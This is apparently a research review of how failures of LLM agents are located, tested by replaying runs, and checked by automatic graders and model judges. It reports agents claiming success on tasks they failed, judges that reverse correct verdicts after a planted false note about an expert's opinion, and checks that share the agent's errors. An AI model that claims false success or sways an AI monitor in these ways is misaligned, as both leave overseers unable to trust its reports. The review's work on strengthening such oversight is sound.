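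Counting the steps alone reached 0.716, because failed runs tended to be longer. The margins of error of the two results overlap, so the advantage of activations over this count is uncertain. On 73 failures without any tool error, the activation method reached only 0.624. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually do not have.

Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a team accepts false alarms on 10% of the good runs. The activation method would then flag about 32 of the failures along with 95 good runs, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If only 10 runs failed, about 6% of the alarms would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

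### Injected errors leave traces

Because expert labels are expensive, some researchers create failures by inserting a known error into a run. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 such runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting and diagnosing failures. However, these artificial errors may look different from real ones.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that weighs the words in one step at a time. It cannot compare a claim with an earlier tool result, so it should miss errors that only such a comparison reveals. Yet it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent in Who&When Pro and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found the faulty step in 59% of the first agent's runs.

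The first group also had a more obvious trace, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. Picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels reached almost 100% accuracy. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, without changing the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points. Developers therefore have reason to distrust a specialised diagnostic model's high scores if it was tested on the same kind of artificial errors it was trained on.

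Injected errors can also change which method looks best. The test set of AFTraj, another benchmark, has 108 injected failures and 55 that agents produced on their own. The table shows how often four methods found the faulty turn.

| Method | Injected failures | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Classifier on a model's activations | 78% | 31% | 62% |
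| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The activation classifier comes first overall, but only because two thirds of the failures are injected. For a developer whose agent fails on its own, the results on natural failures are more relevant, and there the two language models do much better than the classifier. Some of the difference between injected and natural failures may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the set is injected. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 failures on agentic tasks, the difference shrank enough that chance could explain it.

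The choice of measure can also hide differences between methods. In Aegis, the diagnostic model has to name every agent that made an error. On micro-F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### More than one defensible answer

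All these scores rest on the assumptions that the labels are right and that each run has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tanjim et al., 2026) disputes the second assumption. Three experts independently marked every step they judged to have contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two, and 56% by only one.

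The experts disagree partly because they have different ideas of what a correct run looks like. If an agent writes code to answer a question, one expert may object that it should have searched the web first, while another finds the code acceptable.

In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and have models produce a similar ranking from several independent diagnoses. They compare the two rankings with a measure called nDCG. Each step in the model's ranking gets credit that increases with the share of experts who marked it. This credit is divided by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is the step's position in the ranking, so the top positions count most. The score is the total credit divided by the total for the ideal ranking, so it is at most 1.

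Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model, scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. Their conclusion is partly convincing, but a score of 0.44 leaves much room for improvement on long runs. A step that only one expert marked could be that expert's mistake, and nobody tested whether correcting such a step would have made the run succeed.

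Combining one diagnosis from each of three models gave better rankings than combining three diagnoses from the best single model, with scores of up to 0.50 on long runs and 0.82 on short ones. A developer can then check a short list of places where the run may have gone wrong instead of relying on one answer.

### Following an error back to its source

Several recent methods try to separate the original mistake from its consequences. A wrong but plausible tool argument may go unnoticed, while the error messages and failed retries that follow look much more suspicious. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

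Their method, SOAP, uses the activations of a small open model that reads the log. It first gives each step *i* a score *S*ᵢ for how unusual the activations are compared with those in a collection of failed runs. It then estimates, from the model's attention, how strongly each later step depends on each earlier one. (Attention determines how much a model draws on each part of the preceding text.) If *B*ᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step *i*, the final score is

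*S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ

where γ sets how much the later steps count. An inconspicuous step thus becomes a suspect if suspicious steps build on it. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short Who&When logs it was tested on and 34.5% of the long ones. Without the correction for later steps, it found 39.2% and 33.3%, so most of the benefit was on short logs. The collection of failed runs needs no step labels, but the researchers used a separate set of labelled runs to choose γ and other settings.

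Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's activations can reveal more than its answers. A 7-billion-parameter model named the right step in 13% of short logs, while a classifier trained on its activations identified it in 48%. In *ReCast*, however, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that unprocessed activations separated decisive steps from others only poorly. Training may explain part of the disagreement, because a classifier trained on labelled steps can also learn the annotators' habits.

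Other methods work from the text alone by recording which earlier steps each step took information from. In a Who&When run described in *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the final count appeared at step 19. DeFA's model traced the count back through these steps and attributed the failure to the comparison, as the annotators had.

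*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its method, EMFA, traces the wrong answer back through the steps that contributed to it and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model then judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

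With GPT-4o, EMFA found the decisive step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones, compared with 15.9% and 5.2% for all-at-once with the same model. EMFA's results are close to those of the newer models with plain prompts. It is unclear how much EMFA would improve the newer models' results, because it did worse with three recent open models than with GPT-4o. With those three, it found the step in about 40% of short logs and 25% to 29% of long ones.

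EMFA's last stage resembles the definition of a decisive step, but the model only proposes a correction and predicts its consequences, much as the human annotators do.

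## How can a suspected cause be tested by replaying the run?

A diagnosis based on a log is untested until someone makes the proposed correction and lets the agent continue. Replay does this from the middle of the failed run, whereas the substitution tests described earlier start new runs. The tester restores the agent and its environment to their state just before the suspected step, changes that step, and watches what the same agent does next.

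### Restore, replace and compare

A controlled replay of one step has four parts:

1. Restore the state before the step, including the text the model had received and the databases and files its tools use.
2. Carry out a different action in place of the original one, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end with the same settings. Repeat this *k* times, because its choices vary.
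4. Go back to the same state, carry out the agent's original action, and let the agent continue *k* times from there.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a proposed correction by its causal repair:

causal repair = *S*₁/*k* − *S*₀/*k*

Here *S*₁ is the number of successes after the replacement and *S*₀ is the number after the original action. The result is usually given in percentage points.

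Suppose a tester returns to step 3 of the refund run and replaces the search with one for this year's policy. The agent then pays the correct $85 in four of five continuations. The tester also repeats the original search five times, and in two of those continuations the agent finds the restocking fee in the return record and pays $85. The causal repair is the difference between the two success rates, 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. The new search helped, but half of the successes that followed it would have happened without it.

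A tester can also keep the action and change its result. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from a list of ten search results and continuing the run from there. In the refund run, deleting last year's policy page would test whether that page misled the agent. The paper attributes any later difference to the deleted document. That attribution is valid only if the agent would have continued as before with the full list, so this test also needs continuations with the full list.

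### Why a successful second try is weak evidence

Luan and colleagues show that a successful rerun can be misleading. They restarted each of 536 failed runs up to three times without helping the agents, and 6.9% of the tasks then succeeded. The success rate was 4.3% when a model first reflected on its failed answer and 3.7% when a separate critic gave advice. Someone who tested only the critic might have credited it with those successes, even though the agents did better without it.

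The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

A correct answer in a rerun may not mean the agent has overcome the original problem. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they could not extract the weather records from the web pages. In one rerun, the checker accepted the system's answer of 30%, although the system reported that it had relied on general historical patterns.

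Luan and colleagues had more success with replay. Their program looked for suspicious steps, returned to one and gave the agent an instruction suited to the problem. A single attempt repaired 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for replay from a random step without such an instruction. The two methods differed in both the choice of step and the instruction, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

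### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis use causal repair to compare how well different models diagnose failures. Their agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer with customers, orders, internal documents, support tickets and three warehouses. The tasks are to compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Many contain traps, such as an outdated policy, a second customer with the same name, or a memo with a harmless title that changes the promised delivery dates. Some of the hardest tasks require information from photographs and QR codes. An ordinary program checks the final state, including every refund to the cent.

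The researchers collected failures from small models. To exclude failures due to bad luck, they kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They then restarted the agent just before its first irreversible action and kept the failure only if at most one of five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps.

Each of 13 models received the task, the tool descriptions and the whole log, and was told that the run had failed but not why. Each had to choose one step and a replacement for the action taken there. The program discarded or shortened free text in the replacement, so the model could not use it to tell the agent what to do. Before each replay, the program repeated all earlier actions and checked that every result matched the record exactly. It then ran five continuations from the replacement and five from the original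 action.

The table shows six of the 13 models and a baseline that repeats the original action at a random step.

| Diagnosing model | Success after the replacement | Causal repair, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | +40 to +63 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 | +38 to +59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | +32 to +54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | +42.3 | +31 to +53 |
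| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | +26 to +47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | +22 to +43 |
| Baseline: random step, nothing changed | 27.7% | −0.6 | −2 to 0 |

Agents succeeded in 27.7% of baseline continuations even though nobody had corrected anything, which is why the comparison with the original action matters. Claude Haiku 5.5's success rate is only slightly higher than this, but its causal repair is 32.3 points because it chose steps from which the agent would almost never have recovered by itself. Random steps often come early in a run, when the agent still has many chances to do better.

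Grok 4.7 had the highest score, but none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, where Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose to +47.4. The table is therefore a poor guide to which model to use.

A single diagnosis is less reliable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. The causal repair for an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. A developer investigating one important failure should therefore ask for several diagnoses and replay each.

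### A late-delivery failure

In one task, a customer called Louis Michel asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued several refunds, sent an e-mail in step 43 and declared the task complete in step 44. The checker found no fault with the refunds but reported that the e-mail was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

| Diagnosing models | Step | Replacement | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
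|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up order O-53716 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up order O-13801 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

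Gemini 3.8 Flash's proposal changed a refund that was already correct, and the agent could not take the money back. The proposal did worse than leaving the agent alone. A person reading the log might have found the proposal plausible, because calculating the compensation was the hardest part of the task.

Five continuations give only a rough answer about one run. If the new e-mail made no difference, a gap as large as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. A gap as large as 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur about 21% of the time.

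### Comparing repairs with labels

Always naming the last step as the cause of failure can score well against labels, as Naagarajan and Streif found, but changing that step works less well as a repair. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of every run, its causal repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. The model could still choose any action for that step, but the agent had often already made mistakes that one final action could not undo.

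The researchers also tested whether the models that were best at finding the "right" step were also best at repairing runs. They had no human labels, so they counted a step as right if most of the other models chose it. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this choice most often, in 87% of the failures, but came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43.

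This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the repair ranking is too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. When Canale and Soulis ranked the models separately on two random halves of the failures, the two repair rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. Agreement did matter for individual diagnoses. Interventions at the step chosen most often had an average causal repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 at other steps.

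Explaining a failure is also different from preventing it. On the same 62 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair was 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene during the run without knowing the outcome, although three other models showed no clear difference.

All these results concern small agents that fail consistently, and 41 of the 62 failures come from one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, the stronger Qwen 3.8 Flash produced only three consistent failures, and it succeeded in most continuations of each. Replay is harder to use when most continuations already succeed. If the original action leads to success 80% of the time, even a perfect correction can raise the success rate by only 20 percentage points, and detecting that gain takes many more continuations.

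### When two steps cause the failure together

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without proposing a correction. Its program returns to the step and has the same model choose again many times from the same input. If the agent then fails less often, the original choice contributed to the failure. The program can also impose an action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on.

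If the agent chooses again at an early step, it also makes all its later choices again. A harmless early step can therefore seem important because the agent gets another chance at the decisive step. To avoid this mistake, Shah looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference.

In the refund run, this could be the payment in step 6, where the agent can still account for the restocking fee. The decisive step by Zhang and colleagues' definition is instead the search in step 3. The shop can use both answers by improving the search and adding a check before payments.

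Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.3 whenever the agent chooses again. If the replay keeps both original mistakes, the run always fails. If the agent chooses again at only one step, the run fails with probability 0.3, and if it chooses again at both, the run fails with probability 0.3² = 0.09.

Repeating either choice alone thus lowers the failure rate by 0.7. Adding the two effects gives 1.4, which is impossible because repeating both lowers the rate by only 0.91. Averaging over both orders, as in the Shapley value introduced earlier, avoids this double counting:

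(0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

The 0.21 is the further reduction, from 0.3 to 0.09, when the agent has already repeated the other choice. Each step gets a share of 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program used sampling to estimate the shares as 0.44 and 0.45. So the calculation works when the answer is known, but Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases like this one.

### Looking for the smallest repair

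In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for a small change that makes a failed run succeed. For each step, a model proposes three replacements, and the program works out the consequences for the later steps. The step counts as responsible for the failure if any replacement leads to success. The program keeps the successful replacement that shares the most tokens with the original at the same positions, with a penalty for a change in length.

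The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on arithmetic, programming, web questions and medical browsing. In programming, it repaired 41.2% of failures, while asking a model to improve its own answer repaired 80.3%, usually with larger changes. When a model rewrites most of a program, the new version may pass its tests without showing what was wrong with the old one.

The overall figure probably overstates how many causes the method found, because Bonagiri and colleagues required only one success in three tries and did not repeat the original actions for comparison. If an agent would succeed from some step 20% of the time anyway, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even if the replacement actions don't help.

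In the two browsing tests, a model predicted whether the changed run would succeed, without anyone carrying out the run. The repair prompt also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. The repair rate on the web questions was only 21.9% in the main experiment, and it fell by 21 percentage points when the prompt left out the answer.

### A repair is not necessarily the cause

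A correction can rescue a run without removing the reason it failed. If the refund agent pays $85 instead of $100 in step 6, the customer receives the right amount, but last year's policy page is still in the document store and will mislead the agent again. Canale and Soulis make the same point about an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can rescue the run, so causal repair does not show which mistake came first.

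A failed run may also have several separate causes. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that tried to find a web page first by scrolling and then through a calendar, making different mistakes each time. *DoVer* splits such a run wherever the agents make a new plan and tests a suspected cause in each part. It turned 18% of the failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another.

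A failed repair does not prove that the diagnosis was wrong, because the agent may have ignored the correction or made another mistake later. Ma and colleagues reject a diagnosis only if the agents carried out the correction and still failed. By this standard, they could confirm or reject only 30% to 60% of their diagnoses. In ReplayRCA, five of the failed runs failed again in every continuation, no matter which model supplied the correction. Some of those runs probably needed more than one correction.

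### Restoring the exact state is difficult

The reliability of a replay depends on how accurately it restores the original state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how easily a replay can differ from the original run. Liu and Lu took 71 failed runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code without using a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. When the researchers reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

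Most of the 26 additional matches involved login tokens, whose text varied with a randomly chosen expiry time. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the difference shrank to four matches (66 and 70). But the printed text can matter for a live agent, because the model reads it and may respond differently if it changes.

Two restored versions of a run can match on every check and still behave differently. In one case, two versions had the same output, databases and test results. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in both. In one version it added a playlist record to the database, but in the other it received an authorisation error and added nothing. Two login tokens were identical in only one of the versions, and none of the checks covered this difference.

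Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a related problem in a simulation whose tools fail at random. They restored 24 saved states five times each. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed all the differences. This is a reason to compare restored copies with the original run, since comparing them only with each other would have missed the error.

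The model may answer the same request differently when the run is replayed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a commercially hosted model, and none of four comparable calls gave the same answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls did. So a developer using a hosted model can usually compare only success rates over many continuations of the run.

Luan and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing the log. They restart the system but give it the recorded model answers and tool results until it reaches the suspected step, and they stop if any request differs from the record. The run up to that step then matches the original, but only if the software behaves the same way given the same results and the tester separately restores any outside data. After the suspected step, outside services can still change the outcome. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected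 a request that it had answered in the original run.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Resetting a log does not reverse a payment, so ten continuations of the refund run on the shop's live systems could send the customer ten refunds and ten e-mails. To avoid this, the tester needs a copy of the order database, a payment tool that records refunds without moving money, and an outbox that sends nothing. OpsWorld is a simulation of this kind, and Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools.

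The copy has to match the systems as they were on the day of the failure. If somebody has since deleted last year's policy page, the original search will return the current policy, and the agent will pay $85 even without any correction. If continuations from the original action nearly always succeed, either the original failure was a rare accident or the copy lacks whatever caused it.

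## How can an agent's output be checked automatically?

After diagnosing and repairing an agent, a team still has to check whether its outputs are right, and people cannot read every run. Software can compare an output with the final state of the system, with rules and recalculated values, with further answers from the same model, or with a second model's assessment. Each comparison catches different errors, and all are weakest where the check can make the same mistake as the agent.

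### Checking the final state

A final-state checker compares the system's state after a run with the state a correct run would have left. For the refund task, it would check for a single refund of $85 on the right order. The faulty run refunded $100, so that run fails the check. The checker doesn't use the agent's closing message, so it is good at catching false success.

Someone has to work out the correct end state beforehand, which is possible for a test with an invented customer but not for most live requests. If the tester got it wrong, for example by copying $100 from last year's policy page, the checker would pass the faulty run and fail a correct one.

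*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes three requirements for final-state checkers in its checklist for designers of agent tests. The checker should accept every end state that a successful agent could reach. It should also cover parts of the system that the agent ought to leave unchanged, such as other customers' orders. The expected change should be complex enough that a trivial action cannot produce it. Even a checker that meets all three requirements cannot detect anything that doesn't affect the final state.

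### Applying rules and recomputing results

Rules can check an agent's steps. One rule might forbid a refund before the agent has opened the return record, and another might cap the refund at the price paid. Recomputation recalculates a value from the original data, here $100 less 15%. Neither method needs a complete expected end state, so both can run on live requests.

The price cap would allow the $100 refund. Recomputing the refund would catch the error, but only if the program takes the fee from the current policy rather than from the page the agent retrieved.

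*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs the customer's shopping cart after every change by reapplying the agent's successful tool results in order. The reconstructed carts, the product catalogue and the tool log are enough to establish what the agent found and changed. A model judges only what these records can't establish, such as the quality of what the agent told the customer.

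Some errors can be found only by recalculating a number. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives three examples: wrong units, test data that leaked into training data, and experiments run on toy data. Its judge is a model with access to a command line, and it reruns calculations that need little compute when a claim looks suspicious. The judge must also support its own claims with line numbers, file names and exact values, and a separate program penalises vague reports.

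Rules miss whatever nobody thought to write down, such as the new kinds of silent failure in the production system described earlier.

### Asking the same model again

If a question has one right answer and a model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. Two methods compare a model's answers with each other and need no reference answer. Self-consistency (2022) samples several answers to a question and keeps the most frequent one. SelfCheckGPT (2023) samples further answers and tests whether they support each statement in the first, on the assumption that facts the model invents vary more between samples than facts it knows.

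Repetition removes random error but not systematic error. Suppose each numerical answer is off by a fixed amount *b*, which all the model's answers share, plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average of *N* answers then has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*N*

More answers shrink only the second term.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of 30 agents built on the same small model on Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. The teams reduced the error of a single agent by a median of only 1% to 2%. After subtracting the average error on each question, the researchers found almost no correlation between the errors of two teammates. The error that the agents shared was much larger than these independent random errors.

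The refund agent has the same problem. If its search always ranks last year's policy first, all ten runs will give the same wrong answer, $100. Repeating the run would expose the mistake only if the search sometimes returned the current page. So agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Using a second model as judge

A model judge can apply criteria that are hard to express as rules, such as whether an explanation would mislead a customer. Precision and recall describe its accuracy. Precision is the share of the runs it passes that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passes.

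Current automatic judges are useful on web tasks, but they reject many successful runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs labelled by experts, of which 32% had succeeded. The conventional language-model judges had a precision of 77% to 89% and a recall (the share of successful runs they accepted) of 35% to 65%. The strongest judges, including GPT-5.6, reached an AUROC of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Unintended side effects were much harder to detect. Specialised decision models in the same test scored 6.5% to 35.3% on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

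The judge's design matters as well as its model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the paper's Universal Verifier with two older judges on 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

| Judge | Failed runs passed, in-house | Failed runs passed, outside | Good runs rejected, in-house | Good runs rejected, outside |
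|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

Using a newer model in the older judges mostly replaced wrong passes with wrong rejections. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task before it receives the run, so it cannot tailor them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, gives them priority over the agent's claims, and separately checks for side effects that nobody requested.

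The 1% rate makes the verifier look better than it is, because the researchers developed it on those 140 runs. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 outside runs had succeeded, and that the verifier passed about 12 of those along with 7 failed runs. So even with an 8% rate, more than a third of its passes were wrong.

Judges have done far worse at detecting false success. Advani tested whether five models from 2024 and 2025 could tell false successes from real ones in customer-service runs from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The best of 25 combinations of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the same judge the full task specification, which the agent had not received, did not help (0.63).

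A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the judge. These catch rates exaggerate the difference because false successes were more common in the judge's runs. The reported precision and recall imply that they made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could catch only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common false successes are. The classifier also needs training examples from the domain where it is used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67.

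Newer judges may explain the better results on web tasks, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Advani selected failures that look like successes, whereas many failed web runs probably end with the task visibly unfinished.

### Tools, reference answers and other people's verdicts

A judge that reads only the transcript of the refund run sees last year's policy, a $100 refund and a tool that returned "success". Everything is consistent except one entry in the return record. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instructs its judge to trust tool results and database changes and to distrust the agent's own claim to have finished. That helps when an agent claims a refund that was never made, but not here, because the tool did pay $100.

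With access to the document store, a judge could find the current policy. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools help judges on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office documents. Tools for inspecting the final state or searching the web raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59% to 72% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64% to 77%. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on databases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% without tools, so using a stronger model can help about as much as giving tools to a weaker one.

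Judging is even easier with a reference answer, since the judge only has to compare $100 with $85. But someone must first establish that answer, as with a final-state checker.

A judge that uses tools to gather evidence can still be swayed by a false report of someone else's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave such judges a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, a judge reversed 40% of its correct verdicts after seeing the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the run as a failure. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge likewise investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even a remark by someone who had "only skimmed" the run changed about one correct verdict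 in ten. A team should therefore keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's input.

Another option is to tell the judge to look for evidence that the agent ignored, such as the entry "restocking fee applies" in the return record. Wang and colleagues' list of controls that would reach most of the failures they studied includes independent judges that read such unused evidence. A model made that assessment from the logs, and nobody tested such judges on the runs.

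### When the check shares the agent's errors

Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of its outputs, and a check wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs under two versions of the check. One version catches 80% of the errors, while the other catches only 40% because it shares some of the agent's mistakes.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 855 | 855 |
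| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Good outputs among those rejected | 45 of 125 | 45 of 85 |

In general, if the agent's error rate is *e*, the check catches a share *c* of the errors and it rejects a share *r* of the good outputs, the wrong share of accepted outputs is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

Without labels, the team might prefer the worse check. It accepts 91.5% of outputs instead of 87.5%, which makes the agent look better.

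An agent and its check can make the same mistake because they read the same source. A judge that searches the shop's documents with the same search tool may also get last year's policy and approve the $100. Using another company's model as the judge would not prevent this. Different models also make the same mistakes without a common source, probably in part because they learned from similar text.

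Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it were marked as correct.

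Adding judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If *k* judges have an average error correlation φ, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is 2.2. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

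These were ambiguous questions about short texts, and the standard was the majority answer of 100 people, so the exact figures may not apply to agent runs. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the result, because people answering the first set of questions were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes by the same measure.

Choosing judges from different model families is only a partial remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they do so individually with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

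*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and about 2.5% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading verdicts from the models' activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual accuracy of the two judges mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

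Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no labels, in which a judge is asked about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two judges accept both claims in the same pair, they must share an error. For the refund, the two claims could be that $100 is the right amount and that it is not. But a judge that has read last year's policy would accept the first and reject the second, and because those answers are consistent, the test would miss the mistake.

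The best protection against shared mistakes is a check that uses different evidence from the agent's. For example, a calculation based on a fee that the finance department supplies does not depend on the document search.

### Checkers fail too

Ordinary programs that grade agents also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150, and two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%), the agent had not failed. The checker had rejected a good result in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other 7.

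| Benchmark | Runs | Good result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

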